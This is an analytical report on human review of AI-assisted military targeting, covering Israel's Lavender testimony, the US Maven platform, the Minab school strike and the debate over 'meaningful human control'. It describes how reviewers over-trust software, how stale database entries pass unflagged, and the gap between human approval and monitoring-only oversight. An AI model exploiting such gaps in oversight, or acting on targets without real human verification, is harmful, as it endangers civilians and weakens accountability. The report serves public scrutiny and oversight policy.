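A reviewer who identified every person correctly would have prevented the strikes on wrong targets, but not the bystander deaths that the limits allowed. Such a reviewer might not have reduced the number of strikes either. C., an officer, said that when the army called off one attack, his team moved on to the next target, and that another 36,000 were waiting.

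### What the testimony and the denials can establish

The officers described their own work, and some incriminated themselves. One said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. Another said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. People seldom invent such things about themselves, and the Washington Post's sources confirmed the scores and the male-only check. Together, these accounts are good evidence that checks were very thin in at least some units some of the time.

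The testimony is poor evidence of how common the practices it describes were. Officers who were troubled by what they did are more likely to talk to a reporter than officers who spent hours on each file. Israel treats describing military technology without approval as a crime, so sources need anonymity, and readers can't tell whether some of the same people spoke to both outlets. The sources' memories may also be wrong, as the Vincennes crew's were.

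The military's statements have the advantage of coming from a named institution that vouches for them. They are good evidence of what it says its rules were, and they give investigators specific claims to test, but they can't show that tired analysts followed those rules in October 2023. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives full access to its systems.

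Access to the army's records would resolve much of the dispute fairly quickly. If the army approved Lavender's lists for general use, an order from about the third week of October 2023 should exist, and it would show whether independent checks remained compulsory. The results of the hand-checked sample would show how staff defined a Hamas member and which threshold they were testing. Review logs would show how long officers spent on each nomination, which evidence they opened and how many nominations they refused. The target files should list the permitted and expected civilian deaths for each strike, so an investigator could check whether the same limit appears in thousands of them.

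The catch rate would be much harder to recover. After earlier strikes on people, Israeli intelligence checked who had died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The officers told +972 Magazine that the army dropped this check for junior militants to save time, and that they often didn't know whether the target himself was dead. One source recalled a man whom the system placed at home at eight in the evening. The air force bombed the house at three in the morning, after he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. The army found that mistake, but another source said that for most junior targets it received only an air force report on whether the building had blown up. Investigators trying to find the wrong nominations now would have to match the names of the dead to the target files, house by house, and then establish from other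 evidence who had been a fighter.

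## The record of the US Maven system

The US military talks openly about Maven but rarely discloses which strikes the system contributed to, so outsiders know much more about the wars in which officers used it than about any single target it nominated. Most of the evidence consists of casualty counts, reconstructions of a few strikes, and anonymous officials' accounts of how two missiles came to hit a school.

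### From drone footage to a targeting platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones and satellites were collecting more than analysts could look at. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the aim as merging live data from drones, radar, satellites and text to detect threats, study people's routines and track targets. Contractors trained the first recognition models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. By December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, US forces had the models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took its place.

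Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which puts separate data feeds on one screen. It now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record and pushed every branch of the military to adopt it by September, Military Times reported.

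"Maven" can mean the recognition models or the whole platform, and the two can fail separately. A model might label a load of pipes as a rocket launcher. Even if the models make no mistake, the platform can show a wrong target because nobody has corrected a database entry made years ago.

### From detection to approval

A target can reach the platform in two ways. Software may detect something new in a drone feed, as with the farmer's lorry, or staff may load a site that intelligence agencies already have on file, with its coordinates and a classification such as "naval headquarters". Loading a site already on file does not require a recognition model to analyse images of the building.

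Maven then helps staff work out which targets suit the operation's aims. It also recommends weapons and assembles a strike package, the set of documents and instructions for an attack. According to Military Times, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranks the targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

The targeting chain has traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven now sits between the people who provide the first intelligence and those who do the later reviews. A lawyer who opens the target package may find a label, a rank, a recommended weapon and a page of legal reasoning, which look like separate pieces of work. If all four rest on one old database entry, the lawyer has only one piece of evidence.

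### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known figure for how much staff Maven saves comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the system. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that the corps could match the targeting operation of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in 2003.

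If both do the same amount of work, the staff time per target has fallen a hundredfold. A target that once took 50 hours would now take 30 minutes. Losing many of those hours probably did no harm, because they were spent on tasks such as copying coordinates from one system to another or telephoning for a missing photograph. But having more people handle a file also gives more chances for someone to point out that the building looks like a school.

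The comparison measures how many people it takes to produce a given output, so it doesn't separate these two kinds of work. It doesn't show what share of the nominations were correct, or what share of the wrong ones reviewers caught. To compare safety, the army would have to give the same set of targets, with some wrong ones hidden among them, to a small cell with Maven and a large one without it, and count how many of the wrong targets each cell stopped.

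### A vehicle near Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old man named Barakat home from work at an olive press. According to Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (The Intercept, 2026), most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

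The helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

The software apparently made no mistake. It detected a vehicle that the people on watch had overlooked. If the vehicle had been carrying fighters to the compound, the detection might have saved American lives. But a vehicle's outline doesn't show who is inside, so the commander had to judge that from other information, and the public record doesn't show what information he had.

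If Barakat's account is right, the observers' failure to notice the vehicle would have protected the three men. Better detection brings more civilians as well as more fighters to a commander's attention, and in a raid the commander may have only moments to tell them apart. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, so anyone who examined the case in the previous seven years would have had little reason to ask what the software had found.

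### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also compared the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes that sources attribute to US forces. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from those counts.

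| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had still killed 0.39 civilians on average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the remaining 19 come from the higher average death toll per strike.

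The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is thin. The rate rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). If the underlying risk hadn't changed, chance would still produce a gap that large roughly one time in four. The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance, and it fits Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster.

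But US policy changed in the same period. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed an Obama-era rule that required near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths, even without any software.

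The timing could partly separate the effects of the rules from those of the software. The looser rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. If strikes and civilian harm had already jumped between March and December 2017, the rules would be the more likely cause, whereas a jump only after December would strengthen the case against Maven. Airwars records strikes individually, so a researcher could make this comparison, though nine months of strikes would be a small sample.

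Later years suggest that policy strongly influences the number of strikes. Common Dreams cites counts of 63 US strikes in Somalia in 2019 and 51 in all four years of Joe Biden's presidency, although the Pentagon kept and expanded Maven under Biden. With Trump back in office, the US had launched at least 104 in 2026 by 1 December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). So having the software doesn't make a government use it at full capacity, but it may raise the number of strikes a government can carry out once it wants more.

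The death counts are also disputed. The research group New America counted between six and 31 civilians killed in 219 strikes during Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). That is well below Airwars' minimum of 79 for two of those years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 deaths since 2007 for incidents with fair or confirmed reporting. Shabibi's comparison totals 104 across its two periods, so it probably includes some allegations with weaker support. US forces have confirmed five deaths.

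The data support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but they don't show that it increased harm either. Looser rules alone might have led to civilian casualties in one strike in three, and Maven might have reduced this to one in five. Or the looser rules might have changed nothing, and Maven might have caused the whole increase. Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing which strikes began with a Maven nomination, and the Pentagon keeps that secret. The Intercept's article itself calls establishing AI's role in enough cases "nigh impossible".

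Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, and she writes that mistakes carried lower operational risks there. The early models' detection accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain. An army tends to learn least from a weak recogniser's mistakes when it tests the system where those mistakes harm the army least. The analysis is becoming harder to repeat for the present campaign because US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

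### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. If both figures are right, some targets may have come from elsewhere, such as older target lists.

The later totals available to the public have mostly come from the Pentagon. It reported 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks, according to an article in The Atlantic relayed in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). If 99% of those were lawful military targets, 130 were not. Whether the real share was higher or lower can't be determined from the total, because destroying a disused warehouse adds one to the count, just as destroying a command post does.

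The United States chose the pace of the first day. It was starting the war and most of the sites couldn't move, so it could have spent another week on the target list. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Planners wanted that assault to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but a smaller first wave could have left out the sites with the oldest intelligence.

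Ranking targets only by strategic importance doesn't help to find those sites. A headquarters of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy ranks high, and a building that a database wrongly lists as part of one ranks just as high. No public account establishes whether Claude ranked the school in Minab or what information it had about the age of the records.

### How a school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once been part of the compound. Satellite images show that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. By 2017 the school site had separate walls and entrances. An image from 2018 shows bright paint, a football pitch and playground markings.

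In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note about it. The note went into a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting and still listed the site as a Guard facility. The school had a website with information about pupils and teachers, and online maps labelled it a school, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*.

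As the war approached, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, put the Guard's navy high on its list. Staff loaded the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but the officials said Maven condensed much of the work into several minutes. Cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten specialists to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

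Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds on 28 February. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people were killed. Bloomberg later reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian figures went as high as 180, and an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News in March that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed them.

The school's site was itself on the target list, so the missiles seem to have landed where Central Command sent them. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, who had no inside knowledge, thought the main problem was how close the military site was to the school, but officials' later statements make that unlikely. The short distance matters mainly because it explains how the school came to share the base's classification.

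### People, software and a missing alert

Within two weeks, a preliminary inquiry found that Central Command had made a targeting mistake by using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Former military officials then told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, because people had curated the stale data in Maven. On the public evidence, they were right about where the error began. People classified the site and failed to correct the entry when the school opened, and nothing published suggests that a recognition model misclassified children as sailors.

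The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September also described how the error went uncorrected. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. The officials didn't know why the staff expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

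The absence of an alert is reassuring only if the software checks for outdated records. Suppose 50 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If the software flags 45 of them, five of the remaining 955 records are out of date, or about one in 200. If the software doesn't check, the proportion is one in 20. An unflagged record looks the same on screen in both cases, so an officer who wrongly believes the software checks will underestimate the risk about tenfold.

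This is automation bias of the kind that leads to omission errors. Staff could make such an error without believing any false output, simply by assuming that the software would have flagged a problem. "Humans, not AI" is therefore too simple as the explanation, because the way people used the software may have made them less likely to find a mistake that other people had made.

It is much less certain that a staff without Maven would have discovered that the site was a school. They would have worked from the same database, probably under the same pressure. They might have prepared fewer targets, in which case the site might not have made the first day's list, though a supposed Guard naval facility would have ranked near the top.

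### What the approval did not test

If the stale-data account is correct, Central Command followed the rule of final authority at Minab. People chose the aims and reviewed the list, and a person approved the strike. But as far as anyone has disclosed, nobody established whether the building was still military.

A reviewer could have read the file very carefully without finding the error. The coordinates matched the site on record, the site was listed as a Guard facility, and a Guard facility was a sensible target. A lawyer could have applied the law correctly to this information and approved the strike. The reviewer and the lawyer would catch almost no errors of this kind unless one of them looked outside the file.

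Checking the targets against sources outside the database would not have taken long. At ten minutes per target, comparing each database entry with a recent satellite image and an online map would take about 167 hours for 1,000 targets, or one eight-hour shift for about 21 people. That is roughly as many people as the whole 18th Airborne cell had, but very few for a force that was preparing to fire at 1,000 targets in a day.

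This was harder than it looks in hindsight. The staff had a thousand sites and many other things to check, including air defences and how far each weapon's blast would reach. A quick look would also have missed any school that had no website and was in an unmarked building. But Minab was one of the easier cases, because there were years of public evidence and a note by one of the military's own analysts.

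In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab attack and a same-day strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people were war crimes. The mission's report isn't binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

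### An investigation without a published report

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation on 13 March under a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Hegseth promised then that "we'll share it when we have it". The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that investigators had interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but that the military had delayed a related intelligence review.

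On 13 July, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) that members of Congress were demanding the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the strike. The next day, President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Officials said that by September the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. According to IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026), sources said in October that senior Pentagon officials meant to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not given a cause.

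In a letter on 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether the military used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and if so, whether a human verified the target's accuracy. The leaks partly answer the first question and suggest an answer to the second. They don't show who approved the strike, what was on that person's screen, how long the review took, or whether the file gave the date of the last check on the site.

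The timing of the two missiles is also unclear. Captions on news photographs from Minab describe strikes about 40 minutes apart, while a munitions specialist who examined images for Reuters thought the school and the base had been attacked simultaneously or nearly so (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). If the hits on the school were 40 minutes apart, investigators would need to find out whether anybody looked at the damage from the first.

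The leaks also deserve some caution, because the officials chose what to reveal, though they had taken part in the investigation and should know what it found. An account that spreads the fault over old data, haste, staff cuts and trust in software can also make it harder to hold any one officer responsible.

### The case for faster checking

The military's defenders argue that Maven does the slow work of gathering and sorting information and leaves judgement to commanders. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, told a panel in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. Palantir calls its technology critical to protecting civilians in war.

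The Minab strike partly supports them. In 2019 one American military analyst knew that the site had changed, but the information went no further because two systems weren't connected. Maven is meant to connect such systems. If the analyst's notes had been among its 150 inputs, a warning could have appeared beside the target in 2026 without anyone having to remember them. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many it misses.

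Reviewers could use the hours that software saves on assembling a target list to check the targets. Central Command seems to have been able to do this in February. Maven cut much of the list-making from hours to minutes, and an officer could have spent ten of the minutes saved examining a satellite image of Minab. According to the officials, Central Command instead used the time to finish a very long list by the date the administration wanted.

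## What law and policy require of the human decision-maker

The law of war requires the people who plan and approve attacks to check their targets, and this duty is the same whether an analyst or a program nominated the targets. An army that saves hours by using software to compile a target list therefore isn't entirely free to use that time to make the list longer. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

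### Verification, doubt and cancelled attacks

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The duty is to make every feasible effort, so an officer who makes every practicable check and still approves a strike on the farmer's lorry hasn't broken it. Skipping an easy check breaks the duty even if the lorry turns out to be carrying rockets.

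Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites a related weapons treaty for the meaning of "feasible". Feasible precautions are those that are practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An officer can feasibly look at footage from a second drone that is already overhead, but she probably can't wait an hour for one to arrive if a launcher could fire in ten minutes.

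An officer must still verify a target when she is confident that its label is correct. If she is 90% sure that a lorry is a launcher but leaves footage from a second drone unopened, she has probably breached the duty to verify. A colleague who has looked at everything available has not breached it, even if only 85% sure.

The colleague still has to deal with the other 15%. Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. A flatbed lorry fits that category less clearly because armies use lorries too, so Article 50 may protect the driver more than Article 52 protects his lorry.

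Neither article sets a percentage. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and doesn't override the duty to protect troops. The difference between "doubt" and "substantial doubt" can be large. In the district of 100,000 vehicles, the better reviewer approved 1,008 nominations, 198 of them civilian. If each looked about 80% likely to be military after all feasible checks, a ban on attacking in any doubt would rule out all 1,008 strikes, while a ban limited to substantial doubt might rule out none.

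Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A drone operator who sees a farmhand start unloading pipes would have to stop the attack. But a crew that has fired at fixed coordinates and stopped watching would not see this. The Protocol's general duty to take constant care to spare civilians arguably fills part of this gap, since it applies throughout an operation.

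### Which armies these rules bind

The Protocol binds more than 170 states, including the United Kingdom, Australia, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. Those three are bound instead by customary law, the practices that states generally follow and accept as legally required.

In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, published a study of customary law. The study lists the duties to verify targets and to cancel mistaken attacks among the rules that bind every state. The US government criticised the study's methods but accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

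The presumption of civilian status is more contentious. The Pentagon's law of war manual originally stated that customary law contained no such presumption. A 2023 revision instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives. This brings American policy closer to the Protocol, but leaves open how strong that information has to be, such as whether a ten-year-old database entry listing a building as a barracks would be enough.

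### May a commander rely on the software?

Neither the Protocol nor the ICRC's list of customary rules mentions software that nominates targets, so lawyers argue from the general rules.

On the permissive view, a software label is one more report of the kind commanders have always relied on, and a commander may act on it if a reasonable commander would. If the software recognises civilians better than the commander's analysts do, ignoring it might even be a failure to take a feasible precaution. The British declaration recognises that commanders must decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A US tribunal took a similar approach after the Second World War in the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated a Norwegian province because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because of how the situation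 had looked to him.

Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* takes a much stricter position. It argues that distinction and proportionality require a person to assess the particular circumstances, and that software which produces finished target profiles deprives that person of the context they need. Her best example is a civilian who takes part in fighting, who loses protection only while doing so. A reviewer therefore has to know what the civilian is doing now, which a profile built from months of phone records can't show. Villar doesn't object to software that only presents information and leaves people to work out who is a lawful target.

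Human Rights Watch adds that a reviewer who can't detect unreliable inferences is applying the law to information she can't test. The officer who saw "rocket launcher, 0.83" was in this position.

Villar's argument may be too broad, because it could also apply to a human analyst who hands a commander a one-page summary. The analyst decides which facts matter and leaves out the rest, yet few lawyers would say that the commander can't then make a lawful decision. The commander can, however, telephone the analyst and ask what the tubes looked like, while a reviewer often can't question a recogniser in that way. So the lawfulness of relying on software plausibly depends on whether the army has tested it in similar conditions and whether the reviewer can check its output some other way. A commander who relied on the Air Force recogniser that estimated its own accuracy at 90%, without asking whether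 anyone had tested it from overhead, would have a weak defence.

If what counts as "feasible" depends on the time available, an army can reduce its duty to take precautions by moving faster. Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't use time pressure of its own making as an excuse for skipping precautions, though no treaty states the rule that firmly. But military considerations count too, and a surprise attack may save the attacker's soldiers. That could justify haste against an air-defence radar that might move or open fire within the hour. It is a much weaker justification when the target is a fixed building that the attacker has had on file for years. A UN mission's finding that the United States failed to verify the school in Minab is consistent with that reading.

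### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and last updated it in January 2023.

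The United States said at UN talks in 2018 that the requirement for "appropriate" human judgment is deliberately flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and the kind of fighting. It also said that a commander can exercise judgment without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding where, when and why to use it and then letting it select among the targets it finds.

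This flexibility is sensible, because a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles can't study each one, while planners with a week to prepare can study every building. But it also makes the standard hard to fail. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. An investigator would therefore struggle to show that four seconds with the lorry's label was too little judgment.

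The directive covers weapons but not software that only nominates targets for them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the whole chain of software, from combining sensor feeds to selecting targets and deciding when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. That could subject a tool that ranks targets to the same testing and senior review as a missile. It would also make it harder to argue that such software is exempt from Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare.

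A definition wide enough to include Maven could also include a spreadsheet that sorts targets by distance. Villar's distinction between displaying information and generating target profiles offers one possible boundary, but a program that only sorts a list can still determine which targets the officer has time to see.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Section 3(a) orders the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

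The published memorandum does not require a person to approve each strike. It calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would meet that definition. The memorandum holds commanders accountable in a passage about free speech, surveillance and the privacy of American citizens. It mentions foreign civilians only in the opening section, as people whom precise operations can spare. A classified annex, also due within 90 days, may contain more.

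A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. He had reason to ask in advance because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the existing directive to particular weapons.

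The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have written one.

In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of the US targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters saw the document, and their story, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a chapter on the future that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

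A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing the present, so the reply is compatible with the chapter, which is about the future. Together they help explain why Senator Rosen wanted Hegseth to say "always" and why he didn't say it.

### What the Senate committee wanted to add

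In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put more detailed requirements into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require systems to allow human supervision, offer ways to intervene or shut them down, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind target selection. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

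The records would be an improvement, because an investigator could find out why the lorry ranked third and which phone call the software had linked to it. The other requirements still describe what a person must be able to do, and an officer who is able to intervene may never have a reason to. The committee's draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association reports no equivalent rule for conventional strikes, and notes that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons.

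None of this has become law. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reported that Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the war with Iran, and that the Senate had not advanced it by the midterm elections. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that congressional negotiators were still working on a final text.

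### Meaningful, sufficient or appropriate?

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude approval that amounts to pressing a button. For military AI, Human Rights Watch says this means that people must make informed decisions after deliberation, and that systems must work at a speed and scale within their users' mental capacities. By that standard, giving one officer a queue of 1,000 nominations would be unacceptable even if she approved each one herself.

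States that endorse the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from 2023, undertake to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits, make judgments suited to the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it isn't legally binding. It also treats automation bias mainly as a gap in the user's understanding, but a trained officer who knows all the recogniser's limitations could still have only a blurred image to check the target against.

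A UN group of government experts in Geneva has discussed lethal autonomous weapons for years. Villar writes that states in the group have not agreed on what human involvement the law requires, with some accepting "sufficient" or "appropriate" involvement and others insisting on "meaningful" control. The group works by consensus, so a few unwilling states can block an agreement.

Its latest working description covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system that nominates targets for an officer to approve one by one falls outside that description. Even a treaty based on it would therefore leave the lorry's case to the older rules, as Directive 3000.09 does.

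Since 2021, the ICRC has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to prohibit weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and weapons that target people, and to limit the targets, location and duration of use for all other autonomous weapons. It asks for less on decision-support software, saying that such tools should assist human judgment and not replace it.

Russia, India and the United States have all at times resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They have argued that existing law is adequate or that a treaty would be premature, and American diplomats have added that autonomy could make strikes more precise and spare civilians. Some US military leaders say they may have to build such weapons if rivals do. That last argument is weaker for human review of machine-nominated targets, because the obligation to verify targets already exists and applies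 even if a rival is careless.

In December 2025 a General Assembly resolution set up a separate forum, a series of informal exchanges, for states to discuss military AI more generally. The exchanges were held in Geneva in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch used them to call for an immediate moratorium on the use of any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states have rules on data, reliability, traceability and human control.

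A moratorium would stop software from nominating the wrong targets, but people would still nominate wrong targets themselves, as they did in Kabul, and armies would lose any software that turned out to make fewer mistakes than people do. Its wording might still permit tools that search for schools and hospitals near a target, because their findings are reasons not to attack. The strongest argument for a moratorium is that armies have so far published almost nothing to show that their reviews catch errors, and it would put the burden of proof on them.

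### Anthropic's red line

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has its own rule about final authority. Early in 2026 the Pentagon ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. It then sought to change Anthropic's contract to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, and in February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. An appeals court later upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

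Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to fire weapons without a person's approval, and a developer presumably knows a good deal about how its own model fails. The government's case appears in the June memorandum, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that troops depend on. This requirement rests on a reasonable democratic argument that elected officials and the officers under them should decide how to use weapons, because voters can't remove a software executive. But a standard of "any lawful use" protects civilians only as far as the law does.

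Villar's criticism applies to both sides. She accepts that a red line at full autonomy may be ethically valuable, but thinks it implies that human authorisation is the central safeguard. She also argues that armies use human approval to win public acceptance for systems that may undermine judgment as badly as autonomous weapons do.

The reported use of Claude in Maven illustrates her point. A model is permitted to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike, provided that a person approves the strike. The dispute was therefore about something the Pentagon says it doesn't currently do with AI, and it didn't cover the ranking and drafting for which the Pentagon reportedly uses Claude.

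Requiring human approval still has some value, because even a hurried reviewer might catch a few of the software's mistakes, while no reviewer can catch them if it fires by itself. A vendor can also write "no strike without human approval" into a contract fairly easily. Specifying a good review would be much harder, and the vendor would have little hope of enforcing one because it can't watch officers at work in a classified system.

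### Who answers for a wrong approval?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

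One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the later discussion was about the pilots' errors, but Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency. The officer who approves the lorry as a target is in a similar position. Developers, planners and analysts have shaped the nomination she receives, but her name is on the file as the person who approved it.

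Defenders of human final authority reply that someone has to be responsible, and software can't be. International law supports them, since it holds commanders criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, so removing the human decision-maker would make it harder to apply.

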